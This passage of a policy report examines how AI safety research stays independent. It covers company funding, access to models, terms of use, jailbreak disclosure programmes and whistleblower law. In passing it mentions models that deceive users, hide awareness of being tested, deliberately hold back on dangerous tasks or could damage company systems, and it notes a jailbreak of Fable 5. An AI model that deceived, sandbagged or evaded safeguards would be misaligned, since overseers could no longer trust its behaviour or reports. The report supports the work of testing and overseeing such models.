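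Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish the funding of another 16 ethics professors, so the true share with direct funding was between 39 and 71 percent, depending on how many of those 16 had company grants. The study also offers little sign that companies singled out ethics researchers, because 58 percent of all AI professors with known funding had company grants too. They compare the companies' behaviour to the tobacco industry's, but say they cannot prove any intention to influence academics. Evidence of the tobacco industry's intent came out only through lawsuits.

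In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for industry ties. They counted a tie if an author had worked for, collaborated with or received money from Google, Meta, Microsoft or X within the period covered by the journal's disclosure rules. They found ties for 49 percent of the articles, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

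Some editors and reviewers had company ties as well. Of the articles whose academic editor the researchers could identify, about a third had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published articles disclosed this. Including an estimate for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that 80 percent of articles had a tie somewhere in the process. That figure is less certain because it relies on data from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

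These measures are broad. Having co-written a paper with a Microsoft researcher counts as a tie even if the new article is about Facebook. But public records showed only 14 percent of the years of company funding that editors listed on their own CVs, so the study probably missed many ties. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the support, measured in years of funding and collaboration.

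Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) call this kind of pattern "industrial distraction", by analogy with Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise and obesity. The research may be sound and useful, but it draws attention away from the product and toward what users do. The 2026 study can't show whether money changed the researchers' interests or went to people who already had them.

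There is less evidence of this kind on AI. Bosten and Kleinberg found at least one author with a company affiliation on 28 percent of 58,687 papers about language processing published since 2000, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Readers can see affiliations at the top of a paper, but grants and consulting fees are easier to miss. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, did not require authors to declare such payments when Bosten and Kleinberg wrote their paper.

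### Biased results from honest researchers

A before-and-after test would detect company money that changes how researchers work. It would miss industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods already suit it, because those researchers would carry on as before. A case from heart medicine shows how much damage industrial selection can do.

In the late 1970s, some cardiologists believed that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how researchers disagreed about how to test this. A group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Others counted irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster method, and dropped one of them after he identified potentially deadly side effects. The leading funded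 researchers already held their views before any company paid them. The funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became the standard. A large trial in 1989 then showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Ten groups measure how often a chatbot deceives its users, and each publishes two papers a year. The true rate is 10 percent, but their methods differ, and the groups tend to find rates of 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16 percent. The average of their 20 papers is 10 percent, which is correct. The company then funds the groups that tend to find 4, 6 and 8 percent, and each of them triples its output to six papers. The new average is

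(6 × 4 + 6 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 2 × 82) ÷ 32 = 8.5 percent

where 82 is the sum of the other seven groups' rates. Now suppose that a public funder rewards the most productive groups, and the same three double their output again.

| Situation | Papers a year | Average rate found | Share of papers from the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 20 | 10.0% | 30% |
| Company funds three groups | 32 | 8.5% | 56% |
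| Public funder rewards productivity | 50 | 7.6% | 72% |

(All numbers are illustrative.)

Nobody has cheated, and the other seven groups have lost nothing. A reader could partly correct the average by counting each group once, however many papers it publishes. That would stop working as students from the funded groups started their own groups and used the same methods.

Holman and Bruner built a computer model of this process. Twenty simulated researchers choose between a treatment that succeeds 50 percent of the time and one that succeeds 45 percent of the time. Each researcher's method makes the treatments look somewhat better or worse than they are. A company funds anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough to pass a threshold, which lets that researcher run more trials. Researchers update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and newcomers are more likely to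 learn the methods of productive researchers. Company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. It had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour.

In the model, a public funder that rewarded productivity made matters worse, as in the example above, but one that ignored company-funded work when judging productivity improved them. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that the company in this model knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform. They built a version in which the company has to learn this by trial and error, and found that it could still disrupt the consensus. Adding a second funder that chose researchers at random counteracted much of the bias. In practice, most funding lotteries first reject weak proposals and then draw at random from the rest.

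Simulations show that industrial selection is possible, and it happened in research on the heart drugs, but this evidence doesn't show how common it is in AI safety, where methods vary a lot and nobody knows the true rate of deception. The company might even be funding the better methods. If the groups that found the most deception were using flawed tests, more money for the others would move the average result closer to the true rate.

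### Who pays for safety research outside the companies

There is no reliable total for this spending. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest last updated in November 2026, says its figures are often best guesses and some money may appear twice because funders give to one another. The amounts below are for particular programmes, some of them several years old.

| Funder | Source of the money | Amounts and conditions |
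|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | Typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, for work on AI governance |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models (2026) |
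| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Grants to non-profits, chosen by a panel of recommenders |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several donors | More than $10 million at its launch in 2023 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million in 2023, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million |
| The Alignment Project | The British government, with partners including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business | £15 million at its launch in 2025, in grants of up to £1 million |

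The Coefficient Giving figures come from its *Request for Proposals*, which was open to academics, non-profits, companies and individuals in any country. The Schmidt Sciences figures come from Ohio State's *Event Recap*, which also mentions a $500,000 AI safety award to three of the university's researchers.

A single research group can depend on several of these funders. FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, received funding commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, and its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having three funders protects a group if one withdraws, but offers less protection against an interest that all three share. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the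 lead investor and Moskovitz and Schmidt among the others.

This does not make their grants company money. Anthropic does not choose the projects or review the papers, and people who worry about AI safety might sensibly invest in a company that promised to take it seriously and also pay for outside research. But a reader would want to know whether a donor still holds the shares. Researchers could also check for bias by comparing what these donors' grantees and other researchers find when they test the same Anthropic model.

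The OpenAI Foundation has a much closer tie, since it controls OpenAI and much of its wealth is a stake in the company. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes protection against AI's risks. Any grantee whose work lowered OpenAI's value would reduce its funder's wealth.

Companies also give researchers free use of their models. OpenAI's researcher access programme has offered up to $1,000 of credit, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety research. These sums are small, but because the credit only pays for the donor's own models, it can influence which models researchers study, even if the company never asks about the results.

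### Payment and shares among evaluators

Company funding is a more serious problem for evaluators because they judge a particular company's product. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Under this policy, METR need not fear losing a paying customer, but it still depends on the companies for access and on donors for nearly everything else.

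OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder. The secrecy did more harm than the payment because people reading about the score had no reason to ask what OpenAI had seen.

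A ban on fees would still leave an evaluator's staff free to own shares in the companies they assess. Evaluators recruit from frontier developers, and these recruits may own stock worth far more than their new salary. Britain's civil service rules, which apply to staff at the UK AI Security Institute, require officials to declare shareholdings they could benefit through their work and to follow instructions about keeping or selling them. Evaluators outside government could adopt the same rule and extend it to shares in rivals of the company being assessed, since a harsh report on one developer might raise the value of another.

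### The case for taking the money

The best argument for company funding is that much of the research would not otherwise exist. In the example of the ten groups, the company's money paid for 12 extra papers a year, some of which might have contained discoveries that an average would not show. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies involving human participants, and found that lack of funding was the biggest obstacle after lack of time. One researcher gave up a study estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a grant. Another said that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Refusing company money would therefore create its own selection effect in favour of cheap methods.

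Some industry scientists also find the suspicion insulting. Holman and Bruner quote a group of them who call it "completely irrational", arguing that company and university researchers have the same training and ethics. This is a fair reply to an accusation of dishonesty, but it does not answer the argument about industrial selection, which does not depend on anyone being dishonest.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want a complete separation between companies and universities, partly because collaboration gives academics data they could not get elsewhere. Abdalla and Abdalla, who are more sceptical, argue that disclosure only reveals a conflict of interest, and that universities should cut back such relationships or end them. Safety researchers who need a company's model or data would then often have to give up the study, even if public or pooled funding replaced the company's money.

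If the money continues, a reader needs enough information to judge a given study. A useful statement would cover:

- every company that gave the authors money, credits, data or special access in the past five years, with approximate amounts
- the share of the research group's budget that came from each company
- shares and stock options that the authors hold in AI companies, and any job offers
- who chose the question and the method, and whether the company saw results before the authors committed to publishing
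- any right the company had to review, delay or cut the paper
- the same ties for the editor and reviewers

"No competing interests" is too vague because authors disagree about what counts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that independent authors state explicitly that they have no funding, collaboration or employment ties with the relevant companies. Their own statement is a good model for authors who do have ties. In it, they disclose that Google and Meta paid for conference accommodation, and that Microsoft gave money and cloud credits to a research centre where two of them work.

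Even a perfect statement would not reveal industrial selection, because each funded study would be honest. To detect it, outsiders would need to see which proposals the company accepted and rejected, and what methods each applicant planned to use.

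## Getting access to models without legal risk

Researchers with independent funding still need a model to test. If they break a developer's terms of use to test a closed model, they can lose their accounts and, less probably, be sued.

### What each level of access makes possible

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question that needs at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Type messages into the chatbot like any other user | Does the released product, with its filters and hidden instructions, give dangerous advice? |
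| Developer interface with logs | Send thousands of automated requests and record every answer | How often does a rare failure occur? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | Can someone remove the safeguards with a little extra training? |
| Reasoning traces | Read the steps a model writes before it answers | Did the model fail a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it held back? |
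| Weights | Inspect and change the numbers inside the model | Does the model register that it is in a test without writing this down? |
| Internal-only models | Test a model that the company uses but has not released | Could a model damage the company's own systems before outsiders know it exists? |

The second row is mostly a matter of numbers. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations, the number of conversations n that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once comes from

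1 − 0.999ⁿ = 0.95

which gives n ≈ 3,000. Nobody will type that many by hand. Some developer interfaces also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word, so a researcher can estimate some rare answers without waiting for them to appear.

A developer may sell fine-tuning and still hide the model's reasoning, so the levels of access don't follow a strict order. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes raw reasoning as "black-box" access because it is still output. Most outside evaluators get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Reasoning traces can omit things that influenced the answer, so some questions require access to the model's internals. Anthropic used the internals of Claude Mythos Preview to measure "unverbalized evaluation awareness",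 signs that the model registered a test without mentioning it. Someone with only a paid account cannot repeat that measurement.

Short access periods also limit what outside evaluators can test. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones.

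Developers have legitimate security reasons to limit access. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and a leaked record of successful attacks would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting researchers examine a model's internals remotely while the weights stay on the company's servers. But company staff must build and supervise such a system, and some of the privacy tools are still too slow for large models.

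### Terms of use, account bans and the law

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and OpenAI. The terms of popular systems forbade jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and other tests needed for red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

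Midjourney suspended the most accounts. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its image generator produced what he called visual plagiarism. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Nobody knows how common such bans are. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers, and much of their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do this work. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But their sample excludes anyone the rules had already deterred, and they describe colleagues choosing milder topics to avoid trouble.

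Permission from one company doesn't mean the next will allow the same work. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found substantial variation among the terms of five providers in November 2025. Companies also have a growing commercial reason to watch for heavy automated use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now share information to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models by collecting outputs. A research group that sends thousands of requests could look like one of these competitors.

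The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that people don't violate it by misusing information they are entitled to see. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

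Copyright law also looked like an obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works (U.S. Copyright Office, *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access*, 2024). The government considers temporary exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to bypass such measures when testing AI models for bias, harmful output and similar problems. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these requests, supported AI trustworthiness research.

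The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 because there was too little evidence that section 1201 deterred this research, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, attributed the harm to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to the law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes this reasoning because the Office also clarified that common research techniques do not violate section 1201. The refusal is therefore less damaging than it sounds, and an exemption would not have restored suspended accounts anyway, since a company can close an account without going to court.

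### When a model is withheld or withdrawn

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use that ability as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

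The security reasons for the restriction look genuine. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought it sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

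The restriction still hindered safety research. Glasswing partners accepted terms that limited them to cybersecurity, so they had no permission to study whether the model deceives its users. Anthropic gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies, for work on loss of control, manipulation and weapons, but it chose the testers itself. Anthropic's own staff had used an early version since February 24, six weeks before the system card described problematic actions by early versions.

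Researchers can also lose access they already have. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strong safeguards and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

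A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had got around the model's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The episode may discourage reporting, since companies now have more reason to fear what outsiders find, and researchers might hesitate to submit a finding that could shut down the model they study.

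### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies voluntarily commit to two safe harbours, one legal and one technical. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. It would treat their tests as authorised under the computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts through independent review of applications for access, an open appeals process and the return of wrongly suspended accounts. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone.

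The legal promise guards fairly well against criminals calling themselves researchers, because it depends on what people did and requires them to show afterwards that they followed the rules. However, Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge whether they did. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end that because a company could use this discretion to withdraw its protection from anyone whose results it disliked.

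Protecting researchers' accounts is harder because a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for misuse. This would spare companies much of the work, but they could still choose only friendly partners, and a cautious university might refuse to vouch for researchers who want to test the most useful attacks. A company also cannot waive criminal law or another company's claims.

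### Reporting a flaw, and who accepts reports

Many flaws affect several companies' models at once. In 2025 more than 30 researchers proposed a shared system for reporting them, summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). The system would include a standard report form, legal protection for people who report flaws, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every affected developer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how developers and agencies could subscribe to tags through this centre, so that Meta, for example, would receive reports about its Llama models.

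Part of the system now exists as FLARE-AI, a free online tool that turns one submission into a report for several recipients. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ran from 7 to 53 fields. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at launch.

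Companies' own terms have changed unevenly. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not ordinary security flaws, though Infosecurity Magazine notes that it excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or easily found information. The table shows the state of jailbreak reporting in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

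| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (cyberattacks, Fable 5 only) | Open to anyone, unpaid | Yes, once the timing is agreed |
| Anthropic (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons) | Accepted applicants only | Only with Anthropic's express consent |
| OpenAI (the same weapons) | Accepted applicants only | No; the non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
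| Google DeepMind | None in its disclosure programme; feedback buttons in the product | No agreed terms |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | No agreed terms |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No agreed terms |

Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's address in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because addressing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both have a stake in this, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.

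It is sensible to keep a dangerous jailbreak secret while a company fixes it, but secrecy afterwards mostly protects the company's reputation and may stop a researcher from warning a second developer about the same flaw. Anthropic's open cyber programme shows that a company can protect the public without permanent secrecy. However, Anthropic started the programme only after the government had suspended Fable 5, and nothing similar exists for biological weapons.

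None of the five frontier developers appears to have fully adopted both commitments from 2024. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* provides wording they could use for the legal commitment. A company that adopts the statement promises to exempt good-faith research from its terms and not to sue the researchers, but the statement includes no equivalent promise about suspended accounts. CyberScoop's report on the statement's launch named no frontier developer that had signed up.

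### What happened to social media research

Social media researchers had these disputes first. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021, citing its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied that the agreement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Privacy was a legitimate concern in general, but the agreement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

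In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered a replacement to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which left out most newsrooms. Researchers can lose access to an AI model in the same way, without breaking any rule, when the company retires it.

In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, over how the group had collected data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". The group won in that court, but a small organisation still has to pay for months of legal defence, which may discourage other groups from doing similar research.

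The European Union responded with a right of access under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but it does not decide alone. Requests for non-public data became possible in October 2025. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

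Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data held by large platforms and search engines, but not the right to test a model. A similar rule for AI could let a regulator approve researchers and make companies justify a refusal, though any fine for blocking research comes years later.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can put legal pressure on people who have never tested its models. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation. In August, a sheriff's deputy delivered subpoenas to Encode, an AI safety group, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg (2025), *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*).

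OpenAI was then in a lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics, and that using a sheriff to deliver subpoenas was standard procedure (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). The questions about Musk's money fit this explanation. Calvin said they were easy to answer because no such documents existed. He also said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. That demand is harder to connect to Musk. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill.

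The subpoenas went to critics of the company's conduct and structure, so they are not evidence of retaliation for testing a model. But a researcher who publishes unwelcome results and also campaigns on policy could reasonably expect lawyers to take an interest in their correspondence.

### What open-weight models can replace

A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep testing it after its maker changes the terms or closes an account. They can fine-tune it, examine its internals and return to exactly the same version a year later. The licence may still impose conditions. Llama 2's licence, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Large open models also need more hardware than most universities have without publicly funded computing.

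Researchers can use open models to study general questions about training, but not questions about Claude or ChatGPT in particular, partly because open models lack the safeguards around those systems. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a separate program that screens requests. The program blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, a figure that only someone with access to Fable 5 can check. Open models are also of little help in studying dangers that first appear in the most capable systems, at least until they catch up.

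### Choices before running a test

Researchers first have to decide whether their question needs a closed model. If it does, they can ask the company for permission or test under its ordinary terms. Written permission is legally safer, but asking alerts the company and lets it refuse, and going ahead after a refusal makes good faith harder to claim. Researchers who don't ask should at least have a university lawyer read the current terms and any safe harbour, and note whether the safe harbour covers safety research or only security flaws.

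Researchers need to decide whether to accept a non-disclosure agreement before they send the first prompt, because they may never be able to publish a finding submitted under one. The three exceptions that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend are worth requesting. They would let the researcher publish a general description of the work after the problem is fixed or a set period has passed, notify governments, and notify other affected developers. If the company refuses all three, the researcher has to weigh the access and the bounty against never being able to disclose the findings.

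If a research group runs risky tests from a separate account, opened with the company's knowledge, a suspension may not stop its other projects. Researchers also benefit from recording the exact model version, settings and outputs as they work, since the model may no longer be available when a reviewer asks for another run.

Finally, the researcher has to decide when to stop a test. Producing some material, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime whatever the purpose, even with the company's permission. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey gave any guidance on such material. For weapons, a researcher can often show that the safeguards failed without getting the model to produce full instructions, which leaves less to leak.

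## Judging whether a researcher was dismissed for raising concerns

Researchers inside a company have access that outsiders lack, but the company can dismiss them. When it dismisses someone who has criticised its products or research, the researcher often blames the criticism and the company cites a broken rule. Both may be right, because a company can dismiss a researcher for criticism even when the researcher has also broken a rule. The method courts use to resolve such disputes is also useful for judging dismissals that never reach court.

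### What the employee has to prove

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids the actual reason. A dismissal can therefore be unfair and still legal. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, most employees can challenge an unfair dismissal after a qualifying period in the job, whether or not they reported anything. An American researcher can usually do so only under an exception to the at-will rule, such as the ban on retaliation.

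Retaliation is dismissal or other punishment of an employee because of a report or warning. The employee generally has to prove four things:

1. The employee made a protected disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who makes it.
2. The employer knew about the disclosure.
3. The employer punished the employee, for example by dismissal, demotion or threats.
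4. The disclosure helped cause the punishment.

Many American laws protect only reports of suspected lawbreaking. Releasing a dangerous model may be legal, so a researcher who accurately warns about one may not be protected. The employee usually needs only a reasonable belief that the employer was breaking the law, so an honest mistake is less likely to defeat a claim.

An employer's knowledge of the concerns is easy to prove if the researcher emailed them to the chief executive, but harder if the manager who signed the dismissal letter had never heard of them and relied on someone who had.

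### The contributing-factor test

Cause is usually the hardest element to prove, and the result can depend on how large a part the employee's report must have played in the dismissal. Under the contributing-factor test, the employee only has to show that the report played some part. The main ruling on this test is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024).

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and soon afterwards recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray in February 2012, saying that difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss had forced it to cut jobs.

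Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud. The employee must first prove that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The employer can then still win if it shows by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard of proof, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The jury decided both questions in Murray's favour, and the court awarded him about $900,000.

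The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An employee must show that the employer treated him worse because of the report, but he does not have to show that the employer was hostile. An employer that moves a whistleblower because it believes he would be happier elsewhere has still broken the law. This matters in research disputes, where a manager may sincerely think that a persistent critic is a bad colleague.

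UBS had objected that the test would punish innocent employers. If a client leaves because of an employee's report, for example, the company might cut the employee's job because there is no work left. The Court answered by changing one fact at a time. The company wins if it would also have cut the job after the client left for some other reason. For a researcher accused of leaking, the equivalent question is whether the company would have dismissed an otherwise identical colleague who leaked the same document but had never complained.

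After the ruling, two of the three Second Circuit judges in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) found another fault in the jury instructions, which defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. They held that the report must have helped cause the dismissal. For example, if a company asks a lawyer about the risk of being sued before it fires a whistleblower, the report has affected the decision but may not have helped cause it.

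The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). The trial judge ordered a retrial in February 2026, and the parties settled the next month (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower Suit Ends In Settlement After Retrial Order*, 2026). The settlement came 14 years after UBS fired Murray.

### Why close timing proves little

People often suspect retaliation because a dismissal came soon after a complaint. How suspicious this is depends on how often the person complained.

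Suppose companies have dismissed 100 researchers who had raised safety concerns, 10 because of those concerns and 90 for other reasons. Companies that retaliate tend to do it quickly, so suppose also that 9 of the 10 retaliatory dismissals came within two months of the researcher's latest concern. Some of the other 90 will have come that soon by coincidence. If these researchers raised a concern once a year, the chance is 2 in 12, which gives 15 dismissals. If they raised one every three months, the chance is 2 in 3, which gives 60.

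| How often the researchers raised concerns | Retaliatory dismissals within two months | Other dismissals within two months | Share that were retaliatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 9 | 15 | 9 ÷ 24 = 38% |
| Every three months | 9 | 60 | 9 ÷ 69 = 13% |

(All numbers are illustrative.)

Before considering timing, we put the probability of retaliation at 10 percent. For frequent critics, a dismissal soon after they raise a concern increases that probability only to 13 percent. Safety researchers are probably closer to this group, because their job is to raise concerns.

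The result also depends on what share of dismissals we assume are retaliatory to begin with. If 40 of the 100 dismissals had been retaliatory and the other chances stayed the same, the shares would be 78 and 47 percent. People who distrust a company will therefore draw a stronger conclusion from the same dates than people who trust it. Nobody knows the true share of retaliatory dismissals at AI companies.

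Some laws nevertheless give timing considerable weight. A US federal employee can establish that their report was a contributing factor by showing that the official knew of it and acted within a reasonable time, although the Second Circuit has noted that Sarbanes-Oxley has no such rule. Since 2024, California has presumed retaliation in some claims if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. These rules make sense because the employer holds most of the records and has to produce them in response, but the rules are not estimates of what probably happened.

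A long gap between a researcher raising concerns and being dismissed does not rule out retaliation, because a company can wait for a better excuse. But if the company had already decided to dismiss the researcher before they spoke up, raising concerns cannot have caused the decision.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The treatment of other people who broke the same rule is often the most useful evidence, because it helps show whether the company would have dismissed the researcher even if they had not raised concerns. Suppose that, for the 69 frequent critics in the second row of the table, company records show that colleagues who had done the same thing kept their jobs in 6 of the 9 retaliatory cases but only 6 of the other 60. Half of the 12 researchers with such records were then victims of retaliation, so the comparison raises the probability from 13 to 50 percent, far more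 than the timing did. The comparison must be fair, however, since a company may reasonably punish a manager who sends out a secret design more severely than a junior colleague who forwards a meeting invitation.

It also matters whether the rule existed before the complaint, and whether anyone enforced it. A company that starts to enforce a forgotten rule the week after a complaint needs to explain the timing. It may have a good reason, such as a recent theft that made everyone more careful.

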